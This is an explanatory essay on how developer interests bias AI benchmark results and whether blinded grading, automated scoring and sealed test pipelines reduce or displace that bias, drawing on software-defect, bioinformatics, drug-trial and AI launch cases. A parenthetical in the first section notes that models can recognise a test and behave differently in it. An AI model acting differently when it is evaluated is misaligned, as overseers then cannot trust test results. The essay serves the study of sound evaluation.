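# Blinded and Automated Scoring Against Developer Bias in AI Evaluations

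## Where a developer's interest can enter an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Usually, an evaluator gives a model a fixed set of tasks, scores the answers and combines the scores into one number, such as the share of programming problems solved. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators can use to test many models. Buyers use these numbers to compare products, researchers use them to track progress, and companies and governments consult them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

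Companies that build AI models also run many of the tests on them, and they gain more from some results than from others. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes that benchmarks seem cheap and quick enough that AI providers may run them throughout development. Developer bias is a systematic shift in a reported result towards what suits the developer of the tested model, whether or not anyone intends it. Evaluators have three main safeguards against it: graders who do not know whose answers they mark, scoring by software, and sealed procedures that put the test out of the developer's reach. People who study measurement disagree about whether such safeguards reduce bias or only move it to another part of the test.

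### The direction of the interest, and three kinds of error

A company that tests how well its model repairs software faults has an interest in a high score, because that helps sell the model. When the same company tests whether the model can break into computer networks, it has an interest in a low score, because a high one may mean a delayed release or costly restrictions. It also has an interest in low scores on tests for misconduct, such as deceiving users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the interest in high scores when it lists, among the threats to a study, researchers who do not disclose that their jobs or funding depend on showing that AI works. The interest in low scores is an inference from the same logic, and it has exceptions. For example, a firm that sells security tools may want a high hacking score.

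Many errors in evaluation scores have nothing to do with the developer's interest. Random error, for example, shifts a score slightly, in no particular direction, each time the test is run. More tasks and more repeats reduce it, and statisticians can calculate a margin of error, as NIST, the US standards agency, did for 22 language models on three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3.

Honest systematic error does not shrink with repetition, but its direction does not depend on anyone's interest. For example, astronomers used to press a button when a star crossed a wire in the telescope. Impulsive observers pressed early and phlegmatic ones pressed late, each by a steady amount, so observatories could measure the error and correct for it. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) records the period name for this correction, the "personal equation". An AI counterpart would be a marking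 program that rejects every correct answer with a missing full stop.

Developer bias is systematic too, but its direction follows the stakes. It needs no bad faith. An engineer whose own model scores badly goes looking for a bug in the test, and sometimes finds one; when the model scores well, nobody looks. Each correction is honest and the sum of them leans one way. Random error can feed the bias as well. A model that solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.6 scores 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Run the test five times, publish the best run, and the expected score is about 66%. (Models that recognise a test and behave differently in it are a separate source of error, since the trouble there lies in the tested system.)

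### One evaluation in seven steps

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance, divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Splitting the work into seven steps makes the individual choices easier to see, and the company in the example can complete all seven without stating anything false.

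A developer's interest can enter at the first step, when the company says what it will measure. "Repairing faults in software" could mean tracing a failure through a large, unfamiliar body of code, or correcting a single function that somebody has already identified. If the model is good at the easier job, the company can test that, describe the test accurately in the methods section and still put "software repair" in the headline. Researchers discuss this gap between a test and its name under the term "construct validity".

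A developer's interest can also affect the choice of tasks and data, for example when several public benchmarks would be suitable and the developer's model leads on one of them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially reorder the competing methods. If so, a defensible preference for one benchmark may determine which method ranks first. For this reason, the reporting scheme in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers how evaluators generated or selected their items and which rules they used to include or exclude them.

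The harness is the software around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries, and time limits. Engineers who have spent months with their own model know which instructions suit it. They can test every model with the same harness, and truthfully report this, even if they built the harness around their own model.

The operator also makes smaller decisions while running the model. If a server times out halfway through a task, the operator can count the attempt as a failure or restart it. When no written rule covers timeouts, an operator can restart the company's own model and count a rival's timeout as a failure without breaking any rule.

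A developer's interest can enter when someone scores the answers. For example, a code repair may pass all the tests but remove a feature they did not cover. A grader who knows that a colleague's model wrote the repair may consider this a reasonable trade-off, but consider it damage if a competitor's model wrote the same repair.

The metric turns the verdicts into the reported number. A model that succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Both figures are correct, and the company can choose which one to call the success rate.

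Last, the company decides what to publish. The guidelines on randomized trials give two examples of selective reporting: a study that collects eight outcome measures and reports only the two with significant effects, and a team that runs three studies and publishes only the positive one.

In the break-in test, the company can use the same choices to lower the model's score. It can define the danger narrowly, give the model a bare harness, allow only one attempt, and count an almost complete intrusion as a failure.

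These choices also multiply the possible versions of an experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) names six that interact: the prompt, the model, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks each word), the retries, the parsing (how software extracts an answer from the text) and the metric. Three reasonable options for each would give 729 (3⁶) versions. The paper repeats a warning from the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who called this the garden of forking paths. Researchers who never consciously search for a particular result can still mislead themselves, because so many defensible analyses were open to them.

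### What the three safeguards hide, and from whom

Blinding hides the source of an answer from the grader, who may be a person or a second language model. This prevents loyalty to a product from influencing the grade, as long as the answer's style does not reveal its source.

Automated scoring replaces the human marker with a code scorer or a model judge. A code scorer is a fixed program, such as one that runs tests on the repaired software. A model judge is a language model that grades model outputs. Both remove the chance for an interested person to adjust the verdict while marking individual answers. People still write the program or the judge's instructions, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* adds that humans always help create a benchmark's ground truth, the answers that count as correct.

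A sealed pipeline hides the test items from the developer before the test, and hides the result for as long as anyone can still change the analysis. With a hidden test set, developers submit a model and receive only scores. In a blind analysis, the analysts make every choice before they look at the result. Pre-registration is a public, dated record of the design, made before the data exist. It lets readers see what changed afterwards, though it hides nothing.

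NIST opened a sealed testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), companies and researchers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data kept from the developers. A public leaderboard shows the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. Outside data providers supply each dataset and its task, and in the early phases NIST selects those providers by the expected ease and impact of their tests. The tested developer does not pick the tasks but still decides whether to enter.

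| Step | Blinded graders | Automated scoring | Sealed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Say what to measure | No | No | In part: dates the choice, or hands it to an outsider |
| 2. Choose tasks and data | No | No | Yes, if an outsider chooses and hides the items |
| 3. Set up the harness | No | No | In part: stops changes made after seeing results |
| 4. Run the model | No | No | Yes, if an outsider runs it |
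| 5. Score the answers | Yes | Yes | In part: fixes the scoring rule beforehand |
| 6. Compute the metric | No | No | In part: stops a switch after the result |
| 7. Decide what to publish | No | No | In part: a dated plan exposes omissions, and an outside host can publish every score |

Blinded graders and automated scoring each act on a single step. Sealing covers more steps, but it works by changing who makes a choice or when, so a developer can still commit early to a flattering metric. Automated scoring may even create more opportunity for bias at other steps, because when marking takes almost no effort, a team can try forty prompts in an afternoon and keep the best. Written guidance does not always cover the exposed steps. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how evaluators should build their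 own evaluations or how to interpret the results.

### The common task method

The argument that fixed procedures reduce bias has a history in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing the field of relying on hype. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote, and most American research in the field stopped. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition work from the 1970s, describes how the field recovered. Jelinek's group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using metrics that a computer calculated. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that extended the comparison from algorithms to laboratories. Every site got the same data and the same automatic metric, defined in advance. Many researchers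 complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but the method spread to machine translation, text retrieval, summarisation and other problems. Liberman judges that comparison on these terms was "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof".

In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho calls the arrangement the Common Task Framework and credits it with the success of predictive modelling. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) lists his three ingredients: a public training dataset, competitors enrolled in the same prediction task, and a scoring referee to whom they submit their prediction rules. NIST often acted as the referee. Donoho writes in the later *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that the funding, which often went to NIST, paid for collecting the data and running the contests.

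This history is good evidence that common tasks made results comparable and let small improvements accumulate over decades. It is weaker evidence that they reduced bias, since Liberman gives no measurement of bias before and after their adoption. The DARPA programmes also combined an automatic metric with an outside organiser. A company today can use an automatic metric without an outside organiser, by running a public benchmark on its own machines with its own harness and reporting the score.

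### Mechanical objectivity

Daston and Galison use "mechanical objectivity" for an ideal that took hold in the later nineteenth century among scientists who made atlases, the picture books that teach a discipline what a normal organ or a typical fossil looks like. These scientists had come to distrust their own judgement and wanted mechanical reproduction to replace it, but they still made choices. One German anatomist claimed in 1902 that he had left his draughtsman no room for subjective alterations because he checked the drawings against photographs. But for some figures, he had first made a mosaic from cut-up photographs of two or three specimens.

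X-rays caused a sharper dispute once they reached the courts. Surgeons who feared malpractice suits objected that moving the plate, the tube or the limb slightly could exaggerate a deformity, and one New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to the placement. Daston and Galison conclude that the new techniques "shifted rather than eliminated the suspected sources of subjectivity".

*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) attributes institutions' adoption of mechanical rules to distrust. A US law of 1936 allowed the Army Corps of Engineers to build flood-control projects only if it found that their benefits exceeded their costs. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same dam, and their different cost-benefit methods gave contradictory results. Porter's account of taxation is his closest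 example of displacement in the strict sense, where a rule closes off one choice and bias moves to another. Tax accountants find and stretch a loophole, the authorities write new regulations to close it, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new regulations.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks are "made, not found" and that they inherit the omissions and priorities of the communities that build them.

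Rules can still be useful. Porter thinks they constrain people by degrees, and he finds a tax system run on expert discretion almost unimaginable. *Measuring the Machine* expressly declines to reject measurement. The disagreement is over what following a mechanical procedure proves. In an interview in *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss the hope behind objective measurement, which Porter explains as the expectation that any two experts would reach the same result. A code scorer can meet that standard perfectly and still produce a score biased by the choice of tasks.

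### Telling reduction from displacement

The two positions imply different final scores. Suppose a developer reports a score six points higher than a disinterested tester would have, and lenient grading accounts for two of the six. The developer then blinds its graders. If the bias simply falls, the gap shrinks to four points. If the bias moves, for instance into a more favorable harness, the gap stays at six. In general, if a safeguard removes *b* points at one step and a fraction *d* of them reappears at other steps, the gap falls by (1 − *d*)*b*. Reduction means that *d* is close to 0, and displacement means that it is close to 1. It could exceed 1 if a scoring procedure that looked rigorous made everyone less careful about the other steps.

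An experiment that gives the same answers to blinded and unblinded graders estimates *b*, but it cannot estimate *d* because it holds every other step fixed. Estimating *d* requires a developer and a party without a stake to each run the whole evaluation on the same claim, before and after the safeguard is introduced. Medical researchers have long compared results by who ran or paid for the study. A stronger design would randomly assign teams to blinded or open grading and log every prompt, discarded run and metric they tried. The direction of the gap between the developer's scores and the other party's also helps distinguish bias from poor technique. A clumsy harness lowers a model's scores on both software repair and break-ins, whereas choices that follow the developer's interest raise the repair score and lower the break-in score.

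Whether blinding removes bias or displaces it to another step probably depends largely on how the bias arose. A grader who unconsciously favours a colleague's model isn't aiming for a particular score, so once blinding removes the favour, the grader has no reason to make up the lost points. A team that must beat a competitor's published score before launch will notice the shortfall and try to make it up elsewhere, much as Porter's tax accountants do. Displacement is therefore most likely where the developer knows what score it needs and can still adjust some other step after seeing the result.

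## How much results depend on who runs the study

Software defect prediction is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how much a result depends on who produced it. A defect predictor is a machine-learning program that uses measurements of code, such as its length or complexity, to flag the parts likely to contain a fault. Research groups had published many comparisons of classifiers, the algorithms behind these programs, but their results conflicted. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, pooled the comparisons to find out which factors affected the scores.

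Shepperd and colleagues collected 600 results from 42 studies by 23 research groups. Because the studies reported different statistics, they used the published figures to calculate a common one, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the predictions match the actual faults perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in results was explained by the classifier, the dataset, the kind of code measurements given to the classifier, and the research group. The research group accounted for 31% of the variance, while the classifier, which the studies had set out to compare, accounted for 1.3%.

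The dataset explained another 11.2% of the variation in results and the kind of code measurement 5.2%, while 43.6% remained unexplained. A further 6.6% came from some groups getting better results with particular classifiers than other groups did. This figure is a closer measure of developer bias than the 31% for group alone, because a group that reports high scores for every classifier favours none of them. Even the 6.6% could reflect skill, since people get better results with a tool they know well.

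In these studies, software scored the predictions by comparing them with a record of known faults, and nobody graded anything by hand. Blinded graders would therefore have changed nothing, and the differences between groups must have come from the data, the settings, the analysis or the reporting.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on “Researcher Bias”*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that much of the 31% comes from the materials the groups used. Thirteen of the 23 groups had experimented with only one family of datasets, and nine of those had used a single NASA dataset. When a group always works on the same data, readers cannot tell from its results whether the group or the data made the difference. Analysis of variance can hide this problem because it assigns shared variance to whichever factor the analyst enters first. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried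 all 24 orders of the four factors on 1,000 resampled copies of the data, and the apparent importance of group and dataset changed with their place in the order.

To hold the data constant, they then kept only the 126 results on Eclipse, a programming tool whose fault records seven of the groups had used. On a scale where 0.14 marks a large effect, the effect of the research group was 0.127 and the effect of the kind of code measurement was 0.235. They concluded that the group effect had more to do with researchers reusing the same datasets and measurements.

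In *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”*, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) objected that the Eclipse results make up only 21% of the data. They repeated the analysis on the larger NASA family, with 351 results from 14 groups, where the research group explained 21.2% of the variance and the classifier 4.9%. They also conceded that "research group" probably stands in for other things, such as expertise and a preferred technique. When they analysed each factor alone, the dataset explained 31.00% of the variance and the group 31.01%, which supports their critics. The NASA subset doesn't fully separate the effects of group and dataset either, since the family contains several datasets and the groups may have chosen different ones.

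The exchange leaves the size of the group effect open, somewhere between a few per cent and a third of the variance. On either account, the choice of algorithm explained little of how well a published predictor scored. Tracing the group effect to the datasets does not rule out the researchers' influence, because somebody chose those datasets. The main weakness of this evidence is that variance does not show whether a group's results lean in its favour. Groups can differ through skill, habit or convenience alone, so the case for developer bias needs studies in which one party has a known stake.

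### New methods in their inventors' hands

Researchers who invent a method of data analysis have a stake in the results, because they usually have to show that it beats existing methods before a journal will publish it. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting at which one speaker after another presented a program for matching short stretches of DNA to a reference genome. In every speaker's table, the speaker's own program came first and a program called Bowtie came second. The writer, who was sitting next to Bowtie's developer, reasonably concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a reason to favor their own program but much less reason to favor one competitor over another.

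*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. No paper described its method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two performance measures, and when a paper used more than two, the new method usually was not the best on every one. Norel and colleagues attributed much of the bias to selective reporting, which they thought was sometimes inadvertent and sometimes deliberate.

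Judging how often new methods deserve to win requires comparisons run by people who invented neither method, which a survey of winners doesn't provide. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compared inventors' results with neutral ones for software that prepares raw data from a chip measuring chemical marks on DNA. When the inventors of method B publish it, they compare it with an older method A. When the inventors of method C later compare C with both, they also produce a neutral comparison of B with A, because they have no favourite between those two. Inventors ranked their new method above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In the neutral comparisons, the same new methods won 64.3% of the time (49.5 of 77, counting ties as half).

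If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons, so their 64.3% win rate suggests some real progress. The win rate is 30 points higher in the inventors' own papers, which suggests optimism on their part. The gap narrows to 22 points (83.2% against 61.2%) when each test within a paper is counted separately. Buchka and colleagues warn that they did not search the literature systematically, and that they could not calculate margins of error because many of the comparisons come from the same papers. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers came from inventors and expected those to be more favourable, which may have biased his reading of unclear graphs.

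Selective publication could produce a gap like this even if every inventor tested fairly. Suppose a hundred teams each build a method exactly as good as its rival, run an honest comparison, and write a paper only if their method happens to win. The new method will win in every paper but in only half of neutral comparisons. The published record would favor the inventors because of what they chose to publish, so a better scoring procedure would not remove this bias.

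Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the step at which the advantage arises. For each of two jobs, they took two methods with favourable published evaluations and ran each method through the evaluation that the other team had designed. They fixed the methods' settings before looking at any results. Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's design. The researchers also swapped the datasets, competing methods and scoring criteria one at a time, and found that the datasets mattered most.

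One of the methods, PINSPlus, uses molecular data to sort cancer patients into subtypes, which are then tested for differences in survival. On the 34 datasets its inventors used, PINSPlus found significant differences in 25, well ahead of its three competitors. On the other team's ten datasets, it was among the three worst methods by the same kind of count. Yet the inventors had also tested those ten cancer types, with data from the same public archive, and found significant differences in nine. Nießl and colleagues trace the reversal mainly to preprocessing, the cleaning and filtering each team did before the analysis. Both teams used a standard scoring formula, so a reader who checked only the formula would have found nothing wrong.

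The method that held up, NEMO, also sorts cancer patients. Its inventors added it to a comparison study they had already published, so they had fixed most of the design before they had a result to protect. This fits the idea that committing to a design early helps, although it is a single case. For the other job, finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, the method SFMEB ranked first in 13 of its inventors' 15 simulations but last in 17 of the other team's 24. The inventors' study did not entirely favour SFMEB, however, because a software default had inflated some competitors' scores and, without the inventors noticing, made their own method look worse by comparison.

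Four methods are too few for a general estimate, and Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams tuned its design to win. They point out that inventors know their own method better than outsiders do and often build it for a particular kind of data. If so, a method's worse results under another team's design partly reflect real limits on where it applies and partly reflect that team's inexperience with it, so the neutral result isn't automatically the correct one.

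### Developers' AI scores and independent runs

The best-known gap in AI between a developer's score and an outsider's concerns OpenAI's o3 model, previewed in December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult math problems of which earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The research institute Epoch AI had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

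Chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference. The two organisations used 180 and 290 problems, which puts the standard error of the difference at less than 4 points. But the two runs differed in at least four other ways.

The first is the model itself. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and cost, Candid.Technology reported. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of visual reasoning puzzles and had tested the preview, called the public o3 a different model, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation also tested the released model, which scored well below the preview on those puzzles. Because the same outside organisation tested both versions, a developer's favourable testing cannot account for the drop.

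The amount of computation also differed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more work on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists this as a possible reason for the gap, along with a more powerful harness at OpenAI and the change from 180 problems to 290. The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. If the 290 included all of the original 180, a model that solved 45 of those (25%) and none of the others would still have scored 15.5%.

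OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which BusinessGhana notes matched the one Epoch later obtained. The company had apparently measured its model quite accurately under ordinary conditions, then announced the higher figure. Anyone who expected the product to match the announcement would have overestimated its score by about 15 points, although Chen had stated the condition for the higher figure aloud.

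This makes it hard to separate bias from innocent causes. The model version, the computation, the harness and the problems all explain the gap, and OpenAI chose most of them. An engineer may pick an expensive setting because it shows what the technology can do, or because the cheaper one gave an unimpressive score. The score is the same either way, so an outsider would need to know which settings the company had tried and whether it would have announced the expensive one if it had scored lower.

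Independent testers also make mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath after addressing errors in 42% of the problems, so OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch's score of 10% both came from a flawed set. The errors would have affected both runs, and there is no obvious reason they would have favoured either.

The scores in a developer's announcement can change on the day most people read them. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. In one comparison, the score of Fable 5.1, a model from the rival company Anthropic, was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also fell, from 83% to 80.5%, and then recovered, which looks more like a correction to the test than an attempt to hold down a rival.

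The score OpenAI reported for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, rose from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company always verifies its results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The foundation's own test gave 99.9%, almost the same as OpenAI's published figure, but both results came from using an especially powerful harness. On the same day, the foundation measured 62.7% with its standard harness, as it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An independent run can confirm a company's score without showing whether a disinterested tester would have chosen the same conditions.

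These cases can't show the average discrepancy, because journalists write about large ones and rarely report that an outsider reproduced a developer's score exactly. The method that Buchka and colleagues used on bioinformatics software would be quite easy to apply to AI models, since developers' launch tables usually include several competitors. Google's table, for example, could serve as a neutral comparison of an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one, but only in the sense that Google has no favourite between the two. Google's engineers might still run both models badly.

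### Blinded drug trials that the sponsor designs

Drug trials are the closest thing to a test of whether controlling grading shifts bias into other decisions. Drug companies often run trials in which grading is tightly controlled but the company decides nearly everything else. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received which drug. If partisan grading were the main source of sponsor bias, these trials should have similar results whoever pays for them.

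*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies reported this, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

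Poor blinding does not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were 1.25 times as likely as the others to have satisfactory blinding, and they did about as well on concealing treatment assignments and on follow-up. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of trial quality do not capture.

Company-sponsored trials might have better results because they test better drugs. Large trials are expensive, and a company will mostly pay for one when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed. This could explain differences across many different drugs, but it can't explain why two companies that test the same pair of drugs against each other each find their own superior.

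Heres and colleagues (2006) found that pattern among newer antipsychotic drugs and titled their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. Physicians who did not know the sponsor read the abstracts and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored studies. Two companies whose trials contradict each other cannot both be right about which drug is better overall, although each may be right about the particular comparison it set up.

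Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that could have helped the sponsor. They found them in the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, the rules for admitting patients, the statistics, and the wording of the results, none of which depend on an assessor's judgement.

A company comparing its antipsychotic with a competitor's can bias the result through the dose of the competing drug. Too much can cause stiffness and tremor, so setting the dose slightly too high will produce more side effects in the competing group. Setting it too low leaves the illness untreated and makes the competing drug look ineffective. Blinded assessors will rate the patients accurately in both cases, because the side effects and untreated symptoms are real.

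The choice of comparator can similarly favor a company's drug. The company can test the drug against a placebo or an older, weaker treatment instead of the strongest alternative. It can also recruit patients who have already done badly on the competitor. Finally, it can choose a main safety measure that suits its drug, such as movement problems if the drug causes weight gain but little stiffness.

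A clinical trial's comparator, dose and outcome each have a counterpart in AI evaluations. The comparator may be a competitor's older model, the dose resembles the computation and number of attempts each model gets, and the outcome is the benchmark. All three can favour the developer that publishes the results table at a model's launch, even if a program scores every answer fairly.

The drug trials show that bias remains at other steps when grading is well controlled, but they don't quite establish that the control displaced it there. Sponsors may have chosen convenient doses just as often in open trials. We therefore can't estimate *d*, the displaced fraction, from these trials. To do that, we would need to compare the same sponsors' designs before and after blinding became routine.

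The analogy with AI is also loose, and the differences could make bias either more or less of a problem in AI evaluations. A drug trial takes years and uses each patient once, whereas a developer can easily rerun a benchmark. Drug companies must also show regulators their plans and data, and AI developers mostly need not, so bias may affect an AI evaluation more easily than a trial. On the other hand, an outsider who doubts the dose in a trial has to recruit new patients, while one who doubts the harness in an AI evaluation can often rerun the test within days. That check depends on access to the model the developer tested. A drug company has to sell the compound it tested, but an AI developer may release a different model from the one it tested, as happened with o3.

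## Hiding identities from human graders

Sponsored drug trials favoured the sponsor's product even with blinded assessors, but blinding may still remove a good deal of bias from the grading itself. How much it removes depends on how well the evaluator hides the identities and how subjective the grading is.

### A blinded grading, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model summarises legal contracts better than a rival's, and asks lawyers to grade the summaries. A coordinator who will not grade anything gives both models the same contracts. She deletes the models' names and any stock phrases that identify a model, such as a habitual opening line, and puts every summary in the same typeface and layout. She labels each summary with a random code and denies the lawyers access to the key, which lists the model behind each code.

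Surgical researchers do something similar when they cover every patient with the same dressing, large enough to hide any possible incision. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021) describe this technique in *Blinding in Clinical Trials* and add that researchers may invent their own techniques if they hide the relevant information without making the outcome harder to judge. Reformatting summaries can fail the second condition. If one model puts all the deadlines in a table, converting the table to plain text helps hide which model wrote the summary but also removes part of what made it useful. This would benefit a company whose model writes plain paragraphs, so the coordinator should settle the formatting rule before she sees any summaries.

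Next, she randomises the order of each contract's two summaries. If the company's summary were always on the left, a lawyer who habitually prefers the first summary would favour the company every time, and the lawyers would soon work out which side was the company's.

The lawyers grade against a written rubric. It might give one point for each obligation the summary reports correctly and deduct one for each obligation the model invented. Such rules leave little room for opinion, unlike a criterion such as "clear enough for a client". If two lawyers grade each summary separately, the coordinator can see how often they disagree.

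The coordinator reveals which model wrote what only after the lawyers have recorded their grades in a file they cannot change. If she revealed it earlier, a lawyer who had graded the company's model harshly could find a reason to raise its grades.

It also helps to choose graders who have no other part in the project. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in which at least some of the people involved knew who had received which treatment. Only 26% of the trials reported blinded assessment, and 51% did not report whether assessment was blinded. Of the trials in which independent assessors judged the outcome, 71% reported blinding them, compared with 24% of those in which the patients' own doctors or carers judged it. An engineer who has read a model's answers every day for months is in a similar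 position to the patient's own doctor.

### Asking graders to guess the source

After the lawyers have recorded their grades, but before the reveal, the coordinator can ask them which model they think wrote each summary. With two models, random guesses will be right about half the time, so a much higher rate suggests that something revealed the models' identities. According to Monaghan and colleagues, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials stopped recommending this check in 2010, partly because nobody can reliably tell whether correct guesses come from a failed blind or from hunches about whether the treatment works. For example, a patient who recovers will tend to guess that she got the real drug.

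People who judge AI outputs make similar inferences. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the gap was similar for AI-made pictures. In a second dataset, readers who rated poems before guessing who wrote them also tended to attribute the poems they liked to humans.

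The lawyers might likewise attribute the better summary to the model they expect to be better. If the company's summaries are better in 70% of pairs, and the lawyers always attribute the better one to the company, they will guess correctly 70% of the time without recognising either model.

The coordinator can learn more from the guesses by looking separately at the pairs in which the lawyers preferred the rival's summary. Lawyers who simply assume that the company's model wrote the better summary will guess wrong in these pairs. If the lawyers mostly guess right, they have probably recognised the models' styles. A low rate of correct guesses is weaker evidence that they haven't, because lawyers who recognise their own company's model and favour it for that reason will leave few such pairs to examine.

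Evaluators also have to decide how many correct guesses would count as a failure of blinding. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) presents an AI system that writes reports on patients with rare diseases. Clinicians compared five of its reports with published reports on the same cases, in random order and with the sources hidden, and judged which report was generated and which was stronger. Most of the experienced clinicians did not consistently identify the AI reports, meaning that they spotted no more than three of the five. But a clinician who can recognise the AI report 70% of the time would still have about a 47% chance of spotting three or fewer, so a check with so few pairs per person can easily miss a failure of blinding.

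### What blinding changed in medicine and biology

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding on grades far more often than AI researchers have. They usually report it as a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio found without blinding divided by the one found with blinding. An odds ratio below 1 means a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the benefit looked larger without blinding.

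*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies that compared trials, or assessments within trials, in this way. For yes-or-no outcomes that require judgement, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would report a cut of almost half. For outcomes on a rating scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. But in a pooled analysis of four studies that mixed judgement-based and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), which is practically no effect.

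These figures suggest that blinding matters most where assessors have to use judgement, but the different methods of comparison could also explain the difference. The figures of 0.64 and 0.23 come from two separate studies, both of which used trials where blinded and unblinded assessors had rated the same patients. The pooled figure comes from comparing blinded trials with other, unblinded trials.

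The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), used a single method and analysed judgement-based outcomes separately. It compared trials that addressed the same medical question with and without blinded assessors. Across 397 trials whose outcomes left the assessor some discretion, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). Moustgaard and colleagues also scored each outcome for how much judgement it required, from low (heart rate) to high (a depression scale). The ratio rose with the score, from 0.94 to 1.05 to 1.10, whereas it should have fallen if blinding mattered more for outcomes that required more judgement. However, the intervals were too wide to establish a trend in either direction.

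One explanation for the conflict is that blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* raises this objection to MetaBLIND, and notes that comparisons within the same trials found that unblinded assessors overestimated by 27% to 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that such differences should normally exaggerate the importance of blinding, since trials that neglect it tend to have other flaws too. They conclude that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they advise researchers to keep using blinding.

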